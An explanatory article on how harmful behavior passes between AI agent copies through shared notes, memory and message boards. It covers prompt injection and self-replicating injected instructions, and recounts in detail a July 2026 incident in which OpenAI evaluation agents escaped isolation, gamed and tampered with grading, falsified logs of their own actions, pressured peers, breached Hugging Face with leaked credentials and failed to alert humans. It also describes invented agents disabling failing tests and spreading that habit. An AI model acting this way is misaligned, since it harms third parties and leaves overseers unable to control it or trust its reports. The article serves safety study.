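# Spread of harmful behavior between AI agent instances through shared environments

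## How one agent's output becomes another agent's input

Harmful behavior can pass between running copies of an AI model when one copy writes text that another later reads. Companies now run many copies of the same model at once, often on related work, and the copies leave messages, notes, code and web pages where others find them. If one copy breaks a rule and records how, another that would otherwise have kept the rule may break it too. This can happen without anyone planning it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on a board they had made themselves, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group.

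### Models, instances and agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training. Using the model doesn't change its weights, and a company can load identical weights on many machines. Each running copy with its own conversation is an instance.

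An instance's context is the text it takes as input when it produces its next output. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, everything the instance has produced so far and any documents it has received. Two instances with the same weights can behave quite differently because their contexts differ and because each token is chosen partly at random.

An agent is an instance that acts in steps through tools. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names an action such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context. The model then uses that context to produce its next step, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. Everything an agent reads therefore becomes input to its later decisions, and this can include text that another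 agent wrote.

A shared environment is anything that one instance can write to and another can read. Some exist by accident. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, audited public set-ups for testing agents and found that two software containers running separate tasks could pass text to each other over a network that the set-up connected them to by default.

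### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from information

Most software keeps commands and data apart. When a web shop looks up a customer by name, for example, it can use a parameterized query, which fixes the form of the database query before inserting the name, so the database never executes what a visitor types into the name field. This works because the database language, SQL, has a grammar that a parser can check. Natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

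This gap makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was only meant to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that tells a model to score a CV against the job's requirements and pastes the CV in after that instruction. A candidate who hides a line in the CV ordering the model to approve it may get the interview. Security researchers call this form indirect, because the candidate has no access to the tool and only writes something that it will process. David C doubts that any fix will close the gap as parameterized queries did for databases, because a model handles data and instructions in the same way, by predicting the next token from all the text so far.

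Developers mark the boundary between instructions and data by wrapping each part of the context in role tags, which label it as the developer's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning, its reply or the output of a tool. They also train models to obey some roles over others. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these labels help but don't create a hard boundary. Researchers have tried to measure how well models separate instructions from data since at least 2024, when *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* offered a formal definition of the separation and a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone.

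In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally represent the role a text belongs to, such as user text or the model's own reasoning. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag around a token from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested the probe on a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. At least in the model they examined this closely, the style of a passage outweighed its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data,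 the success rate rose from 2% where the probe showed the least role confusion to 70% where it showed the most.

How often injection succeeds depends on the model and on how much effort goes into the planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through emails, files, code and web pages. All 13 models failed some of the time, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation they were breaking into, which real attackers usually cannot, so a single real attack is probably less likely to succeed than these rates suggest. Newer models do better on some tests. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and in none of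 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of those hidden in content that agents process, according to company figures reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

All of these tests concern attacks, and an ordinary note from another agent does not look like one. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injection mostly by recognizing patterns from training, and much less by tracking where a text came from. If they are right, a good score on an injection test is weak evidence about how a model will treat bad advice from another agent.

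### From one agent to the next

In an invented example, a company has several agents, all instances of one model, working on the code of its web shop. Each has its own task and context. They share a notes file for anything that later agents might find useful, and the company requires all automated tests to pass before any change goes in.

Agent A is asked to change how the shop rounds prices. After the change, a test of refund totals fails. A tries several fixes, none of which work, and then disables the test. The remaining tests pass and the change is merged. A writes in the notes that tests of totals are unreliable and that agents should disable them if they get in the way. But the test had caught a real error, and refunds are now a cent short.

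The next morning agent B starts on a discount feature with a fresh context. B follows its instructions to read the notes file first, so A's line enters its context. When B's change makes a test of discount totals fail, B disables the test and adds a line to the notes that confirms A's. A day later, agent C finds two entries that agree. They appear to come from independent experience, but B wrote its entry because of A's.

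Agent A's act is the seed, the first harmful behavior in the chain. The term also covers an input that starts a chain, such as a planted instruction. The line A writes in the shared notes is the carrier, the text that brings the behavior to another agent. Exposure happens when that line enters agent B's context, and adoption happens when B acts on it. When B writes its own line for others to read, that is onward transmission, and the cycle can repeat with other agents.

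| Link | In the example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A disables a failing test | A repairs the fault, or reports that it cannot |
| Exposure | A's line enters B's context | Each agent has its own notes file, or a reviewer deletes the line |
| Adoption | B disables a test because of the line | B reads the line and investigates the failure anyway |
| Onward transmission | B adds a line for later agents | B writes nothing about the test |

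A break at any link stops the chain there. In the last row, however, even if B disables its test and writes nothing, and so affects no other agent, A's original line is still in the file and C will read it. Unlike a message, which may reach one recipient once, a note keeps exposing new readers until someone removes it.

Wu and colleagues describe much the same process in epidemic terms and mainly emphasize the difference between originating an unsafe act and adopting one. A seed, meaning an unsafe act that an instance originates, may be very rare on any single task and still be likely to occur across many tasks. If one task in 10,000 produces a seed, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one seed in 10,000 tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. A model that would hardly ever invent a shortcut may readily follow one that its context presents as settled practice. Testing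 the model only on ordinary tasks, each with a fresh context, measures how often it originates unsafe acts but reveals almost nothing about how readily it adopts them. Whether a chain grows or dies out depends on how many further instances each affected instance affects on average, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number.

A, B and C run on the same weights throughout the example. The notes carry the behavior, so if someone deletes them and restarts B, B is no more likely to disable a test than it was before A started work. In the scheme that Wu and colleagues use, the unit that becomes affected is therefore a session, not the model. Of two sessions running the same model at the same moment, one may be affected and the other not, and a reset session has no immunity against the next exposure. An engineer looking for the fault would find nothing wrong by retesting the model and would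 have to read the notes file.

### Channels

A channel is a route that text takes from one instance to another, and four channels matter most. Messages go from one agent directly to another, or to a board that many agents read. Saved memory is text that an agent stores in one session and loads in a later one. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that a false fact or instruction planted there can take effect weeks later. Code repositories hold the notes, comments, instruction files and code that coding agents read before they change anything. Any agent that can browse can read web pages, and agents can also write to pages that accept edits or comments.

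### With an adversary and without one

Sometimes behavior spreads through these channels because a person designed it to. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, planted an instruction in documents that an agent would process, and the instruction included passing a copy of itself to the next agent. The attacker has to reach only one agent, and agents with no outside contact can end up carrying out the attacker's orders.

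The notes file involved no adversary. Agent A was trying to finish its task and wrote a note it considered helpful. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, reports an experiment at the security company Check Point that isolates the adoption link in a similar situation. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that depended on a file in a folder it was not allowed to open; the correct response was to say it was stuck. Before each step it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates, all of which the experimenters had scripted. The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate reversed its position on the rule, and in 98% when eight did. When teammates openly argued for breaking the rule, violations fell from that series' baseline of 33% to between 9% and 17%. Models may treat explicit pressure as the kind of manipulation they are trained to refuse, and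 a colleague's change of course as just another fact about the situation, but the experiment does not settle this. In more than 400 violations, the agent never cited a teammate's conduct as a reason, so its explanations did not reveal the teammates' influence.

The company tuned the scenario so that the agent began close to undecided, which makes large swings easier to produce, and tested only one model. Because the teammates were scripted, the experiment also could not show whether an agent that had broken the rule would then influence others.

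### Copies of one model

Groups of agents often consist of copies of a single model. The copies have the same weights, so a weakness in one is a weakness in all of them, whereas people in an office have different training and temperaments, and somebody is likely to object to bad advice. Average failure rates can hide how much this matters. A model that fails on 2% of planted texts might fail occasionally on any of them, or it might always resist 98% of them and fail on the other 2% nearly every time. In the second case, a text that gets past one copy will get past almost all the copies that read it. Even models from different companies share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families.

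Shared weights also make it harder to know whether a behavior has spread. If training had left the model with a habit of getting test suites to pass by any available means, B would have disabled its test even without reading A's note. A and B would then behave alike because of a common cause, a shared factor such as the same weights, training or task that produces the same behavior in each of them with nothing passing between them. Contagion, in the strict sense, requires that one instance's output cause another instance's behavior. A log showing two disabled tests with a note in between is compatible with either explanation. To tell them apart, someone would have to run B again without the note, and more than once, since the same agent with the same context does not always do the same thing.

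## The message board shared by 1,200 OpenAI agents in July 2026

The fullest record of agents influencing one another outside an experiment comes from a test OpenAI ran on its own models. On July 7, 2026, the company began launching agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Over the next six days, some of these agents built a message board, used it to look for ways to cheat on the test, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an independent investigation.

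### The agents and their tasks

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets large enough to run for days. All or nearly all of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on two models. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

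Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and OpenAI intended that none of them would reach the internet or one another. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, which did not keep its users' activity separate. An agent could see traces of what others had fetched, and the basic permission to install packages was enough to leave text there for other agents to read.

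Many agents had no honest way to succeed. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its target programs have weaknesses that, unintentionally, cannot be exploited in the way the task demands. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent. An agent with an impossible task and a large reasoning budget has a long time to try other things, and the package store was one of the few things it could reach.

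### An earlier board, erased

Agents had used the store this way before. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking any agent that had it to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. By late June, agents working on ExploitGym were trading techniques there and had gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring alert on June 27 led staff to connect the activity with the evaluation and its improvised board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

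In early July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message, and it restarted the evaluations the next day. By the afternoon of July 8, agents had a new board.

Deleting the first board removed its text but not the agents' habit of communicating this way, because the internal model had trained during the weeks when the board existed. In the example of the shared notes file, by contrast, deleting the notes would have put later agents back where they started. OpenAI later reviewed the model's reasoning during training and found that agents had in rare cases learned to use improvised channels even when the official collaboration tool was off, and that training had reinforced this. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about level, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that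 agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The company thinks the habit generalized from exercises in which working with other agents through the official tool helped them succeed. All instances of the model had this habit when they came to the new store, so their shared training partly explains why a board returned. It does not explain the particular techniques, credentials and instructions that agents then picked up from one another.

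### From one request to 1,200 agents

The main board opened at about 23:00 UTC on July 8, some hours after a smaller one that its founder did not know about. The founder, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had concluded that the weakness it was supposed to use could never yield the flag. It had also noticed other agents in the store. In its chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it acts, it considered that some of them might have the same or related tasks and could help. It left a one-line request for ideas. METR's statements about what agents believed or wanted rest on chains of thought like this one.

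The line would have meant little to an outsider, but agents tended to understand such messages at once. The investigators suggest that this was because the agents writing and reading them were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. One newcomer reasoned, "OH MY GOD! We've found other agents!" Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

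The board's growth then depended heavily on OpenAI launching more batches of agents on July 10 and 11. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. New agents kept arriving and others kept finishing, so these figures do not track an infection spreading through a fixed population. They also exclude most of the agents OpenAI launched, which never used the board.

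METR classified about 37,000 of the messages as sharing information or ideas, 19,000 as questions or requests and 7,000 as results. Communication habits also spread among the agents. They settled on ways to address replies and split files into pieces, and many adopted personal mailboxes, which at least two agents seem to have invented independently.

### A false belief that organized the work

Within about four hours of the first message, agents had found a general method for working out the flag of any task without solving it. Submitting those flags would have earned them a perfect score. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that obtained a flag by an unintended route. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

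Agents called a peer that had seen a worked-out flag "poisoned" because they expected the imagined reader to find the flag in its transcript. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the founder's task and a much larger budget arrived and asked for notes. The founder sent a file of findings and said the scorer was strict about how an agent got its flag. The newcomer took this as fact and set hundreds of agents to work on replacing the software under test, tampering with the grading, and tampering with the record of their actions. Between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack on Hugging Face, most activity on the board concerned these three approaches.

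The message board spread both a technique and the mistaken belief that someone was reading the transcripts. The belief was hard to correct because submitting a flag ended an agent's run, so the agent could not come back and report its score. Agents tried to get around this by leaving behind small programs that would post a message when the scorer ran. One program sent back the beginning of the command that starts the scorer, but this was not enough to show that nobody was reading the transcripts.

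### Assignments and recruits

The newcomer with the large budget became the busiest coordinator on the board. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned, and it sent hundreds of assignments to named agents. METR estimates that its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

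The coordinating agent had no authority over the others. They may have read its requests as instructions, and one researcher pointed out that their training had in certain cases taught them to collaborate with other agents. METR's brief did not include investigating that explanation. Reading the requests as instructions would fit the evidence that models judge a passage's role more by its style than by its source, because an assignment from a coordinator reads much like one from a user.

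Some experiments risked crashing the agent's own environment or destroying its only chance of finishing its task. The coordinator therefore appointed long-running agents as recruiters to find agents with little budget left and talk them into volunteering. The recruiters usually argued that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, and a recruiter pressed it to keep its commitment. In its reasoning, the agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but decided that fairness and the value to others came first. The investigators could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. Another agent, with a very large budget remaining, hesitated to end its run early for a test but gave in after others urged it to.

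In the Check Point experiment with a scripted finance team, open argument for breaking the rule made violations rarer, but on this board it evidently worked at least some of the time. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the recruits had already spent hours cheating alongside the agents pressing them, while the finance agent began close to undecided. The investigators also collected examples of successful pressure without counting refusals, so the recruiters' success rate is unknown.

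Agents also developed rules for working together. They could claim ownership of a piece of shared equipment, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. These rules sometimes worked, but sometimes failed badly, as when one agent announced a risky step and gave others about 40 seconds to object. Because anyone could post under any name, agents could not know who had written a message. On July 13 one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Within about three hours of that report, at least 19 agents had published cryptographic keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

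### The turn to Hugging Face

While looking at Hugging Face on July 9, the founder had found a restricted dataset of runs on a similar test and asked the board whether anyone had credentials. The next morning another agent found and posted working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. For the rest of that day, agents tried to open accounts and request access to private datasets, but mostly failed. Around a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part.

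At about 04:40 UTC on July 11, the agent that had found the credentials got a Hugging Face server to return data that should have been private. A second agent reproduced the result and posted the reproduction. A third dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board for organizing the work. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90%, climbing steeply at around 06:00, and new arrivals peaked between 08:00 and 09:00. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of all messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

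Credentials alone had drawn in a minority of the agents, and nearly all the others joined after a demonstrated result was posted. METR's timeline isn't enough to separate the effect of the posted result from the effects of the alert and of watching hundreds of others change course, since all three happened within hours.

Over these days, agents exploited flaws in the package store to reach the internet and gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Agents also learned to falsify the record of some of their own actions. The investigators detected this in about 7% of transcripts, and every case they detected was a small, obvious test.

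The attack began to fade at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as its main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20.

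Agents evidently did not need to share weights to reuse what other agents had written. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents in a separate evaluation found key material and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the store, and used it to regain administrator access. The later agents ran on a different internal model with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also picked up material from a board written mostly by the internal model, and one of them used a credential from it to read protected data.

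### Two ways to count who joined

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) took part in the attack. METR also reports that over 90% of 533 agents did. Both figures are correct, but they cover different groups of agents.

The 1,200 agents are all those that used the board between July 8 and July 13. Some of their runs ended before anyone had attacked Hugging Face, so the 58% participation rate understates how readily agents joined when they had the chance. The 533 agents are those that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them, or at least 480, took part. That leaves roughly 170 to 220 of the 700 participants outside this group. These were presumably newer arrivals, and the investigators' chart of individual agents shows that those that found the board during the attack joined in very quickly.

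The second figure is more useful for estimating the chance that an exposed agent adopts a behavior, but it needs two qualifications. First, the classifier counted an agent as a participant if it did anything clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the web for exposed credentials, and some agents may have joined only briefly. Second, the 533 agents were a selected group. Most had probably come to the board looking for a way around an impossible task, and all had then spent hours among agents doing the same. An agent with a solvable task and a clean context might behave quite differently.

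### Reasons the agents gave

METR had AI classifiers tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. An agent could receive several tags.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the scorer worked, or reaching it directly | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier runs in private datasets | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
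| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier labeled the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. OpenAI instead says the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions, a familiar kind of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer, and many of them were already confident that their task had no solution. METR acknowledges that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, but its interpretation better explains why agents that could already produce any flag kept going.

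Only a quarter of the agents joined partly because of an assignment, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. Most joined because the posted result made the attack look useful for something they were already trying to do. The investigators emphasize a general inclination to help "peers", and quote many agents giving away discoveries with no benefit to their own task. These explanations seem to conflict, but both can be true, since information about the scorer would have helped everyone on the board. Many agents did not know exactly how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something to share.

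The agents knew that hacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, and none concluded that the hacking was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It explicitly gave its peers' conduct as a reason, which the finance agent in the Check Point experiment never did.

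A few agents held back. One decided that another's activity was malicious and took no part in the attack. Another stopped short of rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using credentials it had no right to. In a third case, an agent with access to someone's email account asked the board to approve or veto writing to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the message as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. Judging by its handle, the agent that cast the veto was the one that had found the credentials and made the breakthrough of July 11. Agents could therefore also use the board to encourage restraint, but this rarely changed what other agents did.

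Almost none of the agents considered telling a human what others were doing. The investigators ran a classifier over all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts to find agents that had thought about it. The classifier flagged ten, of which three to six were genuine, and none of those agents followed through. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anybody outside and did not look for one. Some raised their concern on the board, as if that were the right place to report it. For instance, after seeing a private key in a log, one agent posted a call for urgent containment on the board, where the only likely readers were other agents.

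### What the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and soon had about 285. By tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that this set held only a minority of the relevant activity, roughly 30% according to OpenAI's own check. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for contact with the board. In the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agent that wrote them, so the record of the main board is nearly complete for July 7 to 13. Agents also passed some material through other places.

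The analysis is less reliable than the data. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one summarized a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied. The figure of 700 participants depends on classifications by such agents, as do the counts of reasons, which the investigators had no time to inspect closely.

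OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine and publish. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives the formal period as June 26 to July 13 but says nearly all of its data came from the last week. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased most of the reasoning they cite. They also disclose that they chose some of their wording to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's employees had full access when they wrote the company's report, but they were describing their own employer's failure.

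The investigators could not measure how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without contact with the board. Every transcript in the larger set came from an agent that had such contact, and the investigators could not run the internal model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. Some agents might have attacked anyway. On May 13, two months before the attack, an agent in a training run had used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file, after concluding on its own that the file probably came from there.

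## Do models give extra weight to text written by the same model?

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one model, so most of what they read on their message board probably came from copies of that model. If a model gives extra weight to its own text, harmful behavior will spread more easily among copies than in a mixed group. A model's "own" text here means text from any instance with the same weights, since a new instance has no memory of what earlier ones wrote. "Extra weight" can mean that a model recognizes its own text, rates it above equally good text from elsewhere, or is easier to persuade or instruct with it. It can also mean that a text carries a trait that only a copy of its author picks up. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a model could favor its own style without recognizing whose style it is.

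### Recognizing its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They then showed each model its own summary and one of the same article by a person or another model, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. After further training (fine-tuning) on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were both right more than 90% of the time.

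Other researchers got much weaker results. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. With ten possible authors, a model that always answered no would score 90%, and most models did worse than that. When the models had to name the author, they did little better than chance.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, open conversation, safety questions and code. Models recognized their own writing better when comparing two texts than when judging one. They also tended to pick the better text as their own, so their accuracy was very high against weaker models and worse than chance against stronger ones. This tendency explains only part of the result. When the researchers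 estimated how each model would do against an equally able one, 21 of 23 model set-ups still scored above chance in the two-text format, 17 of them by a statistically clear margin.

They also varied where the text appeared in the context. Sometimes it was part of the user's message, and sometimes it was in the model's own earlier turns, as if the model had written it. Accuracy was typically lower in the second case. With a single text in the model's own turns, every estimate against equally able models was within five points of 50%. Models are evidently bad at noticing when text in their own turns came from another model, as happens when an agent continues another agent's unfinished session. The experiment tested only whether models recognize such text, not whether they act on it.

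### Preferring its own text

Panickssery and colleagues also asked the models which summary was better, and each of the three favored its own summaries more than the other models did. The more accurately a model recognized its own summaries after fine-tuning, the more it preferred them. In another test, they labeled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that wrongly carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2.

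St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by a different model, Qwen 3.0 30B, as its own. When GPT-OSS then judged a ranking test, it placed Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher than before the training. This is good evidence that recognizing text as its own can cause a model to prefer it, at least after training that strengthens recognition. But when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to recognize its own text, it ranked that text lower in five of seven training conditions.

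A model's preference for its own text is easy to confuse with a preference for AI text in general. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item. The models mostly chose the AI-written one, and did so more often than human judges did. In the final version of the experiment, five models judged descriptions of products, research papers and films. Each model picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

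The same five models had written the AI descriptions, so Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, could test whether each one favored its own. Models chose their own product descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over the human ones 77.5% of the time. Across products, papers and films, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true difference may well be zero. The test would have detected a five-point difference 97% of the time, but it provides little information about differences below about three points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The five models date from 2024 or earlier.

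The order of the two descriptions often mattered more than who wrote them. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B chose the first description 92% of the time, and in another, GPT-3.5 chose the second about 90% of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which keeps this position bias from favoring either author but also pulls the results toward 50%.

Żatuchin's survey of other work also reports mixed results. One group gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers, and eight favored their own while nine favored the other model's. The evidence that models favor others in their own family is somewhat better. By Żatuchin's account, judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never scored their own outputs but still rated outputs from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no such favoritism toward each other in the data from Laurito and colleagues.

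### Familiar style and predictable text

A model may prefer its own text because that text is predictable to it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, based on the probability the model gives to each successive token, and low perplexity means the text is close to what the model would have written. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that most judges gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. On this account, a model favors a copy's text because it is predictable, and would also favor text in a similar style from any other source.

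Predictability explains only part of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared judgments of answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked only at the quarter of texts most predictable to each judge. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, judges still scored 1.48 on coding tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. The coding score rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own, so recognition seems to matter there as well.

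Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections that they and other models had made, so the judges had no prose style to go by. Self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored. But the scores changed when the researchers changed only the label saying whose work it was, which perplexity can't explain.

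The evidence fits several small causes of extra weight better than one large one. Models favor a writing style that many of them share, some also show a further preference for their own text, and a claim about who wrote a text can sway them whether or not it is true. All three could add weight to an agent's note to a copy of itself. A note from a different model could also gain weight if it used the same style and claimed the same author.

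### Being persuaded by its own text

The spread of harmful behavior depends less on how judges rate a text than on whether a reader changes what it does. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, with seven models and 2,052 multiple-choice questions. A model first wrote an argument for a wrong answer. In a fresh session, the same model or a different one answered the question, and if it was right, it read the argument and answered again.

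With the longest arguments, models abandoned a correct answer 50.2% of the time when their own model had written the argument and 48.6% when another model had. Each of the seven models both wrote and read arguments, so differences in how persuasive or easily swayed they are mostly cancel out in these averages. The remaining 1.6-point advantage for a model's own arguments is about as small as the one Żatuchin found for preference.

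Individual models varied more. GPT-5.1 abandoned correct answers 21.3% of the time in response to its own arguments and 15.5% of the time in response to other models' arguments. Llama 3.3 70B did so less often for its own arguments (79.3%) than for other models' (83.3%). GPT-5.1 wrote some of the most persuasive wrong arguments of any model, which may explain why its own arguments swayed it more.

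Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session had a larger effect. Although the argument and its actual author stayed the same, models switched to a wrong answer 7.1 points more often on average. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5 4B and less than one point for Gemma 4 26B, and no model became harder to sway. This matters for shared memory, where entries are often presented to an agent as its own writing. Entries that were planted or written by a different agent can be presented the same way.

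Still, which model read the arguments explained 76.7% of the variation in how often they succeeded, while which model wrote them explained 12.0%. A model that gives in easily to its copies also gives in easily to most other models. The study is a limited guide to agents because the researchers deliberately asked for wrong arguments, switched off step-by-step reasoning and used exam questions that involved no action.

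The experiment also tested arguments rather than instructions, for which the evidence is indirect. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined a model that internally represented text in the style of its own reasoning as reasoning, even when the text was inside user tags. A copy's notes would closely match that style, so an agent might treat them as conclusions it had already reached. A different model's notes might have almost the same effect, since current models learn from much the same data and write similarly.

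### Traits passed on through training

A signal that reaches only copies does seem to exist, but the best evidence for it comes from training. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model could acquire a trait from data that had nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

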